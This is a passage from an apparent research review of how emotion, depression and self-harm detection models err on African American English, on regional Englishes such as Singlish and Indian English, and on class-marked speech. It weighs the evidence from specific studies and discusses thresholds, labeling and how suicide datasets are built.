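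## Emotion and depression models on Black Americans' language

Emotion models estimate what a writer feels, and depression models estimate how severe a writer's symptoms are, so both are closer to distress detectors than toxicity classifiers are. Some studies of these models compare African American English (AAE) with General American English, while others compare Black and white people regardless of dialect, and a model can pass one kind of test but fail the other.

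### Measuring how much AAE a tweet contains

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion models on tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They gave each tweet a dialect density, a score for how strongly it shows the features of AAE, rather than sorting the tweets into two dialects. Software searches each tweet for 15 features, including the habitual "be," "done" for a completed action ("she done left already"), "steady" for something that keeps happening, and a missing "is" ("She a nurse"). Each feature gets a value from 0 to 1, and the density is their average.

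The density describes the tweet, not the race of its writer. It correlated at 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the neighborhood, which suggests that it does reflect local speech. But the threshold for a high density was only 0.07, roughly the score of a tweet with one feature fully present. Two of the features involve profanity: the n-word, and "ass" used as a kind of pronoun or intensifier. A tweet could come close to the threshold with just one of these.

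Dorn and colleagues sampled 875 tweets, about half of which made heavy use of African American English (AAE). Twelve annotators rated seven emotions in the tweets as absent, slight or strong. Three of the annotators were Black speakers of AAE. Only their ratings determined the labels for the AAE-heavy tweets, and one or two of them rated each of those tweets. The labels for the other tweets were based on all the annotators' ratings.

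### Anger that in-group annotators did not find

SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of non-angry AAE-heavy tweets and 25% of those with little or no AAE. The table compares it with the three other models that performed reasonably well. Each ratio is the error rate on AAE-heavy tweets divided by the error rate on the rest.

| Model | Anger: false positives, all tweets | Anger: ratio | Sadness: missed, all tweets | Sadness: ratio |
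|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 | 32% | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa GoEmotions | 15% | 2.3 | 42% | 1.3–1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 | 54–69% | 1.3–1.5 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 | 55–70% | 1.3–1.5 |

The 60% figure is partly due to a very low threshold. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if its score reached 0.05, and a stricter cutoff would have produced fewer false positives in both groups of tweets. The ratio between the two groups is a more robust result, because it was above 2 for all four models, including two that return labels instead of scores. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini that its developer trained further on oral histories, folk tales and community publications, reduced the disparity only slightly.

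In-group annotators labeled anger more often than the other annotators, so a reluctance to call AAE angry can't explain the gap. They also agreed with one another more on anger than on any other emotion (kappa = 0.71).

Profanity explains part of the disagreement between the models and the in-group annotators. Dorn and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much each dialect feature influenced the emotion ratings. The average effect of the n-word was 0.29 for outsiders, 0.20 for the models and 0.17 for in-group annotators. For "ass," it was 0.21, 0.24 and 0.17, respectively. The completed-action "done," a grammatical feature, influenced in-group annotators most, at 0.29.

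Some of these differences are small, and an average over three in-group annotators is not very stable. The averages also include only statistically significant effects, which tends to exaggerate them. Still, the pattern fits what linguists know about AAE. Dorn and colleagues cite the linguist Arthur Spears, who describes how speakers embellish sentences to make them more entertaining, turning "Get out of bed" into "Get your lazy behind out of bed." An outsider may mistake this for an insult when an in-group listener would recognize it as playful.

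As with toxicity classifiers, it is hard to say how much of the error comes from swearing and how much from the rest of the dialect. The AAE-heavy tweets contain extra profanity partly because profanity counts toward the density score. Comparing error rates among tweets without swearing would help separate the two causes.

Dorn and colleagues also ran some of the models on all 2.7 million filtered tweets. The models predicted more anger in neighborhoods with more African American residents (a median correlation of 0.27) and less in neighborhoods with more white residents (−0.51). This analysis compares anger predictions with the neighborhood's racial makeup, not the tweet's dialect. Nobody labeled these tweets, so the correlations could include real differences in how often people tweet in anger.

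### Sadness and fear

For distress detection, missed sadness matters more than false anger. SpanEmo missed sadness 3.1 times as often in AAE-heavy tweets as in the rest. If the sad tweets were split evenly between the two halves of the sample, this would mean it missed about 48% of them in the AAE-heavy half and 16% in the other.

The other models missed so much sadness, whatever the dialect, that their ratios could not be much higher than the mild ones reported. On the same assumption, a ratio of 1.4 would mean that GPT-4o-mini missed about 50% of the sad tweets with little AAE and 70% of the AAE-heavy ones. That gap of 20 percentage points would be serious in a distress detector.

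The labels for sadness are much weaker than those for anger, though. In 26 AAE-heavy tweets, one in-group annotator found strong sadness and another found none, compared with 4 such splits in the rest of the sample. Dorn and colleagues counted an even split as sadness. A model that detected no sadness in one of the 26 tweets was therefore scored as missing it, even though a fluent AAE speaker had found none either. In-group annotators also tended to find more emotion in general, and only they labeled the AAE-heavy half, which would add to the sadness that models could miss there. Some of the disparity may therefore come from how the researchers made the labels.

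Fear is more closely related to acute crisis than anger is, but fewer than 60 tweets in the sample expressed it, and Dorn and colleagues left it out of their comparison between dialects. Annotators also had difficulty agreeing on which tweets expressed fear. So there is good evidence that models wrongly label AAE tweets as angry, weaker evidence that they miss sadness, and no evidence either way about fear. The tweets are also more than ten years old. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but AAE has changed since 2014.

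### Depression in Facebook posts

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared people by race and did not measure dialect. The researchers recruited American adults who shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depressive symptoms. From 2,179 people, they selected 434 Black and 434 white participants with similar ages and the same balance of men and women. About three-quarters were women, and the average score indicated mild depression. The median amount of writing was about 12,600 words per Black participant and 14,300 per white participant.

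Psychologists have long associated depression with frequent use of "I," "me" and "my," perhaps because depressed people dwell on themselves. Rai and colleagues found this link only among white participants. Black participants with severe symptoms used these words no more than those with none. Use of the words varied by a similar amount in both groups, so a lack of variation among Black participants doesn't explain the missing link. Black participants also used "I" more overall than white participants.

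The researchers grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and found 23 topics expressing negative emotion that became more common as depression increased across the whole sample. For five of them, covering despair, self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, the link held for white participants but not for Black participants. The researchers found no reliable difference by race for the other 18, so these topics may still have carried some signal of depression in Black participants' posts.

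Dialect could have contributed to one of the five differences. The self-criticism topic includes the word "i'ma" alongside "mess" and "wreck," as in "I'ma mess." In AAE, "I'ma" usually means "I'm going to," so the word could be part of a self-criticism in one post and a plan in another. This can't be checked without a measure of dialect.

Rai and colleagues then trained one model on the white participants' posts and another on the Black participants' posts, and tested each on people it had not been trained on. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported depression.

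| Model trained on | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Even the strongest of these correlations is modest. Suppose a platform used the first model to flag the highest-scoring tenth of each group. If the scores followed a bell curve, the platform would catch about 26% of the most depressed tenth of white participants and about 15% of the most depressed tenth of Black participants. Flagging people at random would catch 10%.

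A weak correlation means that a model's scores are a poor guide to which Black people are depressed, not that the model underestimates their depression. Such scores can cause false alarms as well as missed cases. If a platform applied one threshold to everyone, the balance between the two errors would depend on whether Black users' scores were generally higher or lower than white users'. A model that had learned to treat "I" as a symptom might even score Black users too high, since they use the word more. Rai and colleagues did not report error rates at a threshold, so their study supports the claim that such a model works poorly for Black users, but not that it mainly misses their depression.

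### The dispute over public posts

Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in ways they did not measure, such as other kinds of words or tone of voice. De Freitas (2024) objected in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that the results may have more to do with Facebook than with Black people, because Facebook posts are public and many people hide their feelings from an audience that may judge them. Black users who also face racism have further reason to keep their feelings for private conversations. De Freitas added that Black Americans differ widely in education, income and cultural identity, and that a short post gives a model little context.

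The researchers do not rule this out. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Guntuku, a senior author of the study, said that the team did not know the exact reason for the result. He suggested that it might reflect differences in how people use social media, how much they disclose there and what words they use for depression. Rai said in the interview that depression may not show in Black participants' *social media* language. This explanation is narrower than the paper's because it leaves open that depression may show elsewhere.

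Privacy seems to affect what a model can detect. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* describes a study of text messages in which people with more depressive symptoms used more first-person pronouns and negative emotion words, but only when writing to close contacts. It also describes a study that found text messages more useful than tweets for detecting depression. Both results support De Freitas's general point, but privacy would explain the racial gap only if Black users also held back more in public than white users do, which neither study tested.

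The link between "I" and depression may also depend on what people write about. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, asked 457 students to write about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" more in the sad stories (a correlation of 0.15) but not in the happy ones (−0.05). If Black participants in the Facebook study posted about painful events less often, the link could have been missing from their posts even if it was present in their speech. This is a guess, since only 46 of the students were Black and the study did not compare races. The result also shows that "I" reveals little about depression even in a mostly white and Asian group.

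In a second letter, *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) pointed out that the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on white participants (0.20) than on Black ones (0.13), although a model normally does best on the kind of people it was trained on. Wang argued that neither of the original paper's explanations accounts for this and that it casts doubt on the results. Chance is a simpler explanation, because with 434 people in each group, a difference between correlations of 0.20 and 0.13 is well within ordinary sampling error. The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is not, so this objection does not undermine the main finding.

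Rai and colleagues used word counts and BERT, an early language model that they did not adapt to the task. Wang and De Freitas both argued that better models might succeed where these failed. A weak model can miss a signal that a stronger one would find, so it was premature for Rai and colleagues to conclude that depression may leave no trace in Black people's language.

### A newer model and private interviews

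Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared an adapted model with a prompted one on transcripts of clinical interviews, where people have more reason to be frank than on Facebook. The labels came from participants' answers to an eight-question depression survey. For the adapted model, the researchers took Mental-RoBERTa, which was already trained on mental health text, and trained it further on the interviews. It identified 46% of the depressed Black participants and 71% of the depressed white participants.

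The published averages also imply that the model had a lower false positive rate for Black participants, about 4% compared with 20% for white participants. The model evidently gave Black participants lower scores whether or not they were depressed, a pattern that would lead a distress detector to miss people.

GPT-4o-mini did much better for Black participants than for white participants. When the prompt included one example interview, Junias and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 84% for Black participants and 66% for white participants. This fits the argument that newer models can detect depression in Black people's language when the setting is private. But Mental-RoBERTa failed on the same interviews, which suggests that privacy alone is not enough.

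However, only nine of the Black participants were depressed. If Mental-RoBERTa had detected two more of them, it would have detected about the same share of depressed Black and white participants. Other research cannot easily make up for this small sample, because many studies reuse the same interviews. Five of the ten studies in a table in the 2026 review *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* used this dataset or an extended version of it.

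Junias and colleagues also tried to make the models fairer. In one prompt, they told GPT-4o-mini to look for markers such as first-person pronouns and negative emotion words, which had failed for Black participants on Facebook. In another, they added an instruction to treat people equally regardless of race. Neither prompt consistently changed the racial gaps.

Training Mental-RoBERTa to minimize error for whichever group had the highest error raised the share of depressed Black participants it identified from 46% to 74%. But the false positive rate for Black participants rose from about 4% to 29%, and the model became less accurate for white participants. Another method penalized differences in training error between groups. With that method, the model identified 98% of depressed participants in both groups but wrongly flagged about 85% of those without depression.

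The second method scored 0.996 out of 1 on the researchers' measure of fairness. That measure compares only the share of depressed people that the model detects in each group, so a model can score high by flagging almost everyone.

### Race in the records of deaths

Death records, one source of labels for judging distress detectors, may also be less reliable for Black people. Investigators record the intent as undetermined when they cannot decide whether a death was a suicide. In *Using natural language processing to improve suicide classification requires consideration of race* (2022), Rahman, Mozer and colleagues analyzed case narratives of suicides, homicides and undetermined deaths in 37 states in 2017. They trained models to separate known suicides from known homicides, then applied the models to the undetermined deaths.

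A model trained on people of all races classified fewer than half of the undetermined cases as suicides. Using separate models for each race, Rahman and colleagues estimated a suicide rate for Black people similar to the rate typically detected among white people. They concluded that officials often misclassify Black suicides. The phrases that best predicted suicide also differed by race.

Investigators, not the people who died, wrote these narratives, so the differing phrases don't show how Black people express distress. They may reflect how the people died or how investigators write about them. The models also learned only from deaths with a known cause. Undetermined deaths may be different, and nobody knows their true causes.

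If Rahman and colleagues are right, though, the problem would distort tests that check distress detectors against death records. Suppose a detector flags a Black man who later dies by suicide, and officials record the death as undetermined. The test would count the correct flag as a false alarm. If the detector had not flagged him, the test would count the miss as a success. More unrecorded suicides among Black people would thus make a detector appear to miss fewer Black people than it did.

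### Too angry and not sad enough

A model can overestimate anger and underestimate sadness in the same group's language because the two emotions have different cues. A model that treats swearing as a cue for anger will overestimate anger in people who swear for other reasons. The same model will underestimate people's sadness if it relies on phrases they don't use when they are sad.

In the invented message "I miss his ass," sent by someone whose brother has moved away, "his ass" is a pronoun meaning "him," and the message is affectionate and a little sad. A model that associates "ass" with hostility may give it a high anger score. If the model must choose a single emotion, choosing anger also means missing the sadness. SpanEmo can assign several emotions at once, so it could wrongly detect anger and still detect the sadness.

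The effect on a distress detector would depend on which emotions it uses. A detector that treats anger as a warning sign would raise more false alarms on AAE, while one that relies on sadness would miss more people in distress. A detector that uses both could make both errors, and the total number of flags might not reveal them. Suppose two speech communities each have 1,000 people, 50 of them in distress. The detector flags 40 of the 50 and 60 others in the first community, and 25 of the 50 and 75 others in the second. It flags 100 people in each, but in the second it raises 15 more false alarms and misses 25 people in distress instead of 10.

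Dorn and colleagues found that all four models falsely detected anger and missed sadness more often in tweets heavy in AAE. That finding concerns the dialect, including AAE by writers who are not Black, whereas the Facebook evidence concerns Black people, including those who write in General American English. A Black woman who never uses AAE online might not be misread as angry, but a depression model could still miss her symptoms. To separate the effects of race and dialect, researchers would need to record both for the same people, along with a measure of distress that does not depend on the text.

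## Regional and class-marked speech

Most research on dialect and software errors concerns African American English (AAE). Researchers have also tested software on regional varieties of English, but seldom for detecting distress, and there is little direct evidence on social class. Region and class are also easy to confuse, because people with strongly regional speech are often poorer than people without it.

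### Idioms of distress

Medical anthropologists call the local ways people express suffering "idioms of distress." According to *Speaking of Hunger*, a study of food shortages in urban South Africa, the anthropologist Mark Nichter developed the concept, and families and communities recognize these expressions as signs of trouble. The idioms are not diagnoses. *Still Standing Inside*, a study of trauma in Namibia, explains that they depend on a person's social setting, which psychiatric terms are meant to leave out.

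One English example is "nerves." In *Experiencing Cancer in Appalachian Kentucky*, a man recalling his treatment spoke of "all the nerves and things I was having," and a woman said her husband "couldn't motivate and get around." The researchers think such wording played down people's distress but also captured nuances that clinical terms lack. English words can also take on local meanings in other languages. *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men* describes how young men in the slums of urban Bangladesh talk of "tension," which can cause sadness or result from it and can lead to "brain hang."

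A keyword list containing "depressed" and "hopeless" would miss the message "My nerves are so bad I've quit going out." A trained classifier might even treat the phrase as a sign of good health, because researchers often find depressed users for training data by searching for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression." That search would miss someone who has "nerves" and has never seen a doctor, and that person could end up in the comparison group. The idiom probably appears in the training data of a prompted language model, but the model may still interpret it as ordinary nervousness.

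Adding "nerves" to the list would flag this writer, but it would also flag people who are only nervous about a driving test. Idioms of distress can express anything from mild stress to profound suffering. They also come into and go out of use, so a list needs regular updating. These are predictions based on how detectors work, because the anthropologists did not test software.

### Depression detection in seven countries

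Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, tested depression classifiers on people who tweeted mainly in English from seven countries. They searched for phrases such as "I'm depressed" and manually checked 1,556 of the users they found. Only 267, about one in six, were genuinely disclosing depression. The team added 264 comparison users from the same countries and removed the disclosure phrases from the tweets so the classifiers had to rely on other language.

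The classifier that caught the most cases detected 90% of the depressed users in Australia, Britain and the United States, but only 48% of those in India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa. The other three classifiers also missed more people in the second group.

The 90% overstates accuracy, because the classifier was much more likely to flag people in the richer countries, whether or not they were depressed. If the comparison users were split between the two groups of countries in the same proportions as the depressed users, the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the comparison users in the richer group and about a quarter in the other.

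The samples included only 19 depressed users from India and 15 from Nigeria. Country is also a rough stand-in for dialect. Some users mixed English with other languages, and people in different countries may write about different things. Ali, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their search phrases may have missed local ways of disclosing depression, so people who use idioms of distress are probably underrepresented even in this test.

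### Sentiment and sarcasm

A detector that can't recognize sarcasm may take a bitter joke literally. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, Britain and India, and had native speakers label them for sentiment and sarcasm. They trained nine language models on each variety of English. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for texts with and without the label.

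| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The models were clearly worse at judging sentiment in Indian English. The gap in sarcasm scores may not be real, because sarcasm made up 42% of the Australian comments, 22% of the British and 13% of the Indian, and this kind of score tends to be lower when one label is rare. Labeling comments by coin flip would score about 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42, respectively, and the models scored above that by a similar, small margin in all three countries.

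Training on one country's sarcasm also made the best model worse at recognizing sarcasm from the other two, while its sentiment judgments lost relatively little accuracy. If recognition of dark humor transfers as poorly between countries, a detector that recognizes British jokes about death may still misread Australian ones.

In a sample of the best model's errors, Srirag and colleagues found 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts, compared with 7 in 53 British texts. They did not count the features in texts that the model had labeled correctly, so dialect may not have caused the errors. They also treated each country as having one variety of English, although they note that people in Sydney may speak differently from people in Perth. We therefore cannot tell from the British scores how well the models handle Scottish or Northern English.

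Tests on varieties within the United States have mostly used exam questions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) retested three language models on questions they had answered correctly in standard American English, this time reworded in other varieties. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy fell by 7 to 17 percentage points in Southern English, 6 to 13 in Appalachian English and 8 to 16 in African American English (AAE). Accuracy could only fall, since the models had started with a perfect score, and any rewording might have caused some errors. But Southern English caused about as many errors as AAE, so models' difficulty with AAE is probably not unique to that variety. In *Trans-EnV*, which converted six tests into 38 varieties of English, accuracy dropped by as much as 46%.

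A model may also understand a dialect and still be biased against its speakers. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested associated dialect speakers with stereotyped traits. The bias was often stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it contained a sample. Telling a model which dialect it is reading may therefore not make it fairer, although similar information made human annotators more lenient in Sap and colleagues' experiment.

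### Self-harm detection in Singapore

The most direct evidence about self-harm detection in a regional variety of English concerns Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 moderation systems on 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations. They report that most of the systems flagged a common Singlish exaggeration about suicide as serious self-harm, although human annotators recognized it as frustration. The abbreviation "kms" can cause the same false alarm, but engineers outside Singapore are less likely to know the Singlish phrase.

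Chua and colleagues give no false positive rate for such phrases, and their labels may be inconsistent. They used language models to label the texts, and the instructions they gave the models list a very similar exaggeration, about failing exams, as an example of suicidal thoughts. If the models followed that example, the test would have counted some false alarms as correct flags.

For the milder of two levels of self-harm, F1 on the Singlish texts ranged from 0.20 for DuoGuard, a small open model, to 0.72 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. These scores do not show how much harder Singlish is than other English, because the researchers deliberately added texts that fooled some of the systems and did not test General American English versions of the same texts.

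Some of the same researchers later built a larger collection of indirect expressions of distress, described in *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026). It contains 10,003 prompts, about 90% of them from Singaporean sources and the rest from public datasets. Some are anonymized forum posts, and the others are posts that language models rewrote as messages to a counseling chatbot, search queries or answers to an intake form. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the rewritten prompts and judged that about 10% had not preserved the seriousness of the original.

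The labels distinguish harmless figurative speech, such as "Work is killing me today," from general distress, self-injury without a wish to die, and suicidal intent. They also record why the person may be writing and what a good reply would do, such as ask a question, offer sympathy or suggest professional help. Ten mental health experts from Singapore helped refine the labels and pointed out expressions young people use, including "sewer slide" for suicide.

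Three peer-support workers and three clinicians then labeled the same 30 prompts. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of labels two people shared by the number of different labels the two had chosen between them, so two people who each chose four labels and agreed on three would score 0.6. The average overlap was 0.51 among the peer-support workers and 0.55 among the clinicians.

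Agreement was much better on suicidal intent, the label that matters most for detection, at 0.90 in both groups on a measure similar to kappa. Among the clinicians, agreement about general distress was only 0.25. The peer-support workers hardly agreed on whether to give advice (0.07). With only 30 prompts, these figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the disagreement was about milder distress and how to respond to it.

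Six people could not label all 10,003 prompts, so Tan and colleagues built an automated stand-in for each person, using a language model and that person's 30 sets of labels. The stand-ins each classified between 27% and 55% of the prompts as harmless. A detector's false positive rate on this collection would therefore depend heavily on whose judgment counted as correct.

The researchers asked five language models to reply to 2,001 of the prompts, once as a peer supporter and once as a clinician. Three other models judged whether each reply was appropriate and whether it did everything a stand-in had recommended. The table gives the share of replies that met both conditions, from the strictest stand-in to the most lenient. The researchers did not calculate a false positive rate.

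| Model | As a peer supporter | As a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 65–91% | 37–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62–89% | 37–68% |
| GLM 5.2 | 51–84% | 33–66% |
| Grok 4.3 | 44–81% | 29–57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46–79% | 27–57% |

The choice of stand-in affected the scores more than the choice of model did, partly because some stand-ins recommended more actions per reply, which made a perfect score harder to reach. The models nearly always offered sympathy when a stand-in recommended it (91% to almost 100% of the time), but asked a recommended follow-up question only 60% to 83% of the time. A model can offer sympathy without understanding the idiom, but a follow-up question might reveal what the person meant.

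These scores do not measure how well a model detects distress. A model that sympathized with every tired office worker could score well on sympathy while treating harmless complaints as distress. The collection also has no matching prompts in General American English, so it cannot be used to test whether Singaporeans get worse replies than Americans. It could still be useful for measuring false alarms if people first labeled enough of the harmless prompts by hand.

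### What researchers have measured about class

Researchers have measured errors in detecting depression and sentiment in regional speech. They have studied class only by measuring how people's wording differs and how well general language software handles it. The claim that distress detectors make more errors on working-class people is an inference from those results.

For *Classist Tools* (2024), Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues collected 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 television shows and films and classified each title by its main characters' class, race and region. Speech recognition software made more errors on American shows about lower-class characters and on those about Black characters. If a voice chatbot screens transcripts for distress, such errors could garble or remove the words that indicate it.

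Three language models also had higher perplexity on lower-class characters' dialogue, meaning they predicted it less well. This held among white American characters, so race does not fully explain it. But each group's dialogue comes from only a handful of shows, and a show about drug dealers differs from one about wealthy families in subject matter as well as class. Scriptwriters may also misrepresent how working-class people talk.

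Class and region overlap in the British titles. Those classified as purely lower-class, including *Trainspotting* and *Derry Girls*, were set in Scotland or Northern Ireland, while the upper-class ones were set in England. If a model predicts *Trainspotting* less accurately than *The Crown*, the cause could be Scottish speech, working-class speech or both.

*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) used prompts from real people rather than fiction. The study asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder and share recent chatbot prompts, which yielded 6,482 prompts. Those from people on the lowest three steps averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for people on the highest three. People lower on the ladder also used slightly more concrete words and were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you" to the chatbot.

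These differences could make a distress detector more or less accurate. Longer messages give it more evidence, which should reduce errors. But if people of lower socioeconomic status also describe their troubles more concretely, they may mention an unpaid bill and a week without sleep instead of hopelessness, and a detector that relies on emotion words would miss more of their distress. The difference in concreteness was tiny, though (2.66 against 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5), and people choosing prompts to show a researcher would probably have left out any about a crisis.

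Swearing is unlikely to cause a large class gap in errors, since the difference between working-class and middle-class swearing in Britain had almost disappeared by the 2010s. Idioms of distress may matter more. *The Rebel Body* describes poor sugarcane workers in northeastern Brazil whose attacks of "nervos," with trembling and fainting, seem to be partly a coded way of expressing chronic hunger. Whether class also affects how English speakers express distress to a chatbot is unknown.

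## Does the bias carry over to crisis detection?

Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag African American English (AAE) more often than General American English. Engineers build distress detectors in much the same way, so it is natural to expect the same bias. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. Swearing, dark jokes or dialect features are more common in some groups' ordinary speech than in others'.
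2. The data that engineers use to train distress detectors link those features to the distress label.
3. Detectors rely on that link when they score a message.
4. Neither the surrounding conversation nor the choice of threshold cancels the effect.

If all four premises are true, people in these groups get extra false alarms. If the data instead link the features to safety, more of their crises should be missed. No published study appears to report a self-harm flag's error rates by dialect, so the evidence for each premise is indirect.

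### How people write in a crisis

Some groups swear, joke about death or use dialect more than others in ordinary speech. These differences may not carry over to the messages a detector scores, because people may not write to a crisis service the way they write to friends.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (*EMPATH*, 2026) analyzed 2,478 conversations about grief from Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message. All the people seeking help identified as Black or African American. The dialect model that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets rated AAE as the most likely variety for only about 6% of the texts. For less than 1%, it gave AAE a probability above 80%, the usual cutoff in toxicity studies.

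The model may have missed some AAE, since it was trained on older tweets, not texts about grief. People may also write more formally to a stranger who is there to help. Either way, tests on tweets full of AAE probably overstate how much dialect a single crisis message contains. The effect could still add up over a conversation. In a sample of 100 conversations, people seeking help sent about 34 messages each, so 6% would be about two messages per person, and more for those who use AAE heavily.

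### How researchers build suicide datasets

AAE became associated with toxicity largely because researchers searched Twitter for words that are common in AAE. Suicide researchers also use word searches, but they search for different words.

For *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) built a typical dataset from a Dutch forum where 12- to 18-year-olds seek support. They collected posts that users had tagged with terms such as "suicidal thoughts." Annotators found suicidal thoughts or behavior in 569 of these posts and none in 138. To get more examples without suicidal content, the researchers drew 1,300 random posts from the rest of the forum, excluding any that contained "dead," "kill" or a few similar expressions.

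The exclusions kept the labels clean, and a check of 200 random posts found only one with suicidal content. But they also removed every random post in which a teenager was "dead" from laughing or wanted to "kill" a brother. Fewer than one in ten of the posts labeled non-suicidal came from the tagged group, where such words were allowed. A classifier trained on this data is therefore likely to associate any talk of death with danger.

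This procedure therefore supports the second premise for exaggeration and gallows humor. The support is weak for swearing, because posts by people at higher risk contained only one or two more swear words per thousand words. There is hardly any support for dialect. Speakers of AAE have no obvious tendency to use a tag like "suicidal thoughts" more than others, so AAE may not become accidentally associated with distress as it did with toxicity.

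AAE may be rare in both halves of a suicide dataset. Researchers cannot easily check, because they seldom know who wrote the posts. *Mental-LLM* (2023), which tested language models on mental health datasets mostly from Reddit, could not compare accuracy between population groups because the anonymous data lacked full demographic information.

A detector trained on little AAE has to rely on what its underlying language model learned about the dialect earlier, which may not be much. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research in which AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. This scarcity makes errors more likely, but they could be either false alarms or missed cases.

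Some researchers may remove unusual speech without meaning to. For *MHDash*, a platform for testing mental health chatbots, Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026) dropped posts whose scores on two readability formulas fell outside an acceptable range. Such formulas depend on the length of sentences and words, so a long post without punctuation can score as extremely hard to read. If people who write that way are also more likely to use nonstandard spelling or dialect, the filter removes a disproportionate share of posts with those features, though nobody has measured this.

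Psychology experts labeled a selection of the remaining posts. GPT-4o then turned posts into 1,000 conversations between a person seeking help and a supporter. Each person's troubles came from a real post, but GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Language models tend to continue in General American English even after an AAE opening, so much of any dialect in the original posts was probably lost. A detector could therefore do well on these conversations without having been tested on how the original posters write.

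The labels also depend on very few readers. On the Dutch forum, two annotators labeled the same 100 posts, with a kappa of 0.66, and settled their disagreements by discussion. One of them then labeled the other 607 tagged posts alone, so where one of those posts could be either a joke or a disclosure, the label reflects that person's sense of how teenagers talk.

### What the detectors rely on

A correlation in the data harms detection only if the detector relies on it. The best classifier on the Dutch data clearly relied on words about death. Its F1 score was 0.96 overall but 0.88 on tagged posts that mentioned suicide without expressing suicidal thoughts.

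The difference is larger than it looks. If every post in that harder group was non-suicidal, a weighted F1 of 0.88 means the classifier wrongly flagged about 21% of them. Its published precision and recall imply it wrongly flagged only about 3% of all non-suicidal posts. A teenager who discusses suicide without being suicidal was roughly seven times as likely to be wrongly flagged as the average writer of a non-suicidal post. Even so, the classifier classified almost four in five of these posts correctly, so it had learned more than a list of words.

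There is no comparable test for dialect. The closest evidence is about emotion models. Dorn and colleagues found that these models label tweets with many AAE features as angry too often and as sad too rarely. Gong and colleagues found similar errors in crisis conversations. In one, a parent wrote in AAE about feeling alone and hiding it from the children, and mentioned that a son sometimes understood. The emotion model labeled the message hopeful because of the remark about the son.

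A distress detector that made this mistake would miss someone in pain, not raise a false alarm. But the message contains a hopeful detail that might have misled the model in any dialect, and nobody tested a General American version. The model was also small, with 3 billion parameters, because privacy rules barred the researchers from sending the conversations to a commercial service. Gong and colleagues consider the labels on AAE texts unreliable but think these texts were too rare to change their overall results.

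### Thresholds and context

Even a slight bias in scores can have a large effect on how many messages a detector flags. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve, and a company sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of them. If one group's way of speaking raises its scores by 0.27 of a standard deviation, the detector flags 2% of that group's harmless messages. The group's scores would still overlap with everyone else's by almost 90%, so the bias would be hard to see in a chart of all the scores.

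A shift of the same size in the other direction causes missed cases. If the detector catches 90% of people at risk in general, it catches about 84% in a group whose scores are 0.27 standard deviations lower. Changing a shared threshold changes both groups' error rates but not the gap between their scores.

Context does not reliably correct the scores. Gong and colleagues found that their emotion model labeled single messages slightly more accurately without the preceding conversation. Context helped a classifier recognize more disclosures in young people's Instagram messages, but it also made the classifier misjudge more exaggeration.

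Human review corrects some false alarms but no missed cases. The fourth premise is therefore more likely to hold for missed cases than for false alarms, at least where a company pays for review.

### When slang counts as a sign of safety

If slang and swearing mostly appear in jokes in the training data, detectors may learn to discount them. This is the most serious objection to expecting more false alarms.

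Whether the bias carries over can depend on which forum researchers choose for comparison. Suppose 10% of the posts on a suicide forum contain a certain slang word. If researchers compare them with posts on a general forum for teenagers, where 40% contain the word, it divides the odds of distress by four. A post that otherwise had a 67% probability of distress, or odds of 2 to 1, drops to 33%, below a 50% threshold. If the comparison forum is about geopolitics and only 2.5% of its posts contain the word, it multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability from 67% to 89%.

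These percentages are invented, and real classifiers do not weigh each word separately, but both kinds of forum appear in published datasets. The same way of writing could make a teenager prone to false alarms with one detector and to missed cases with another.

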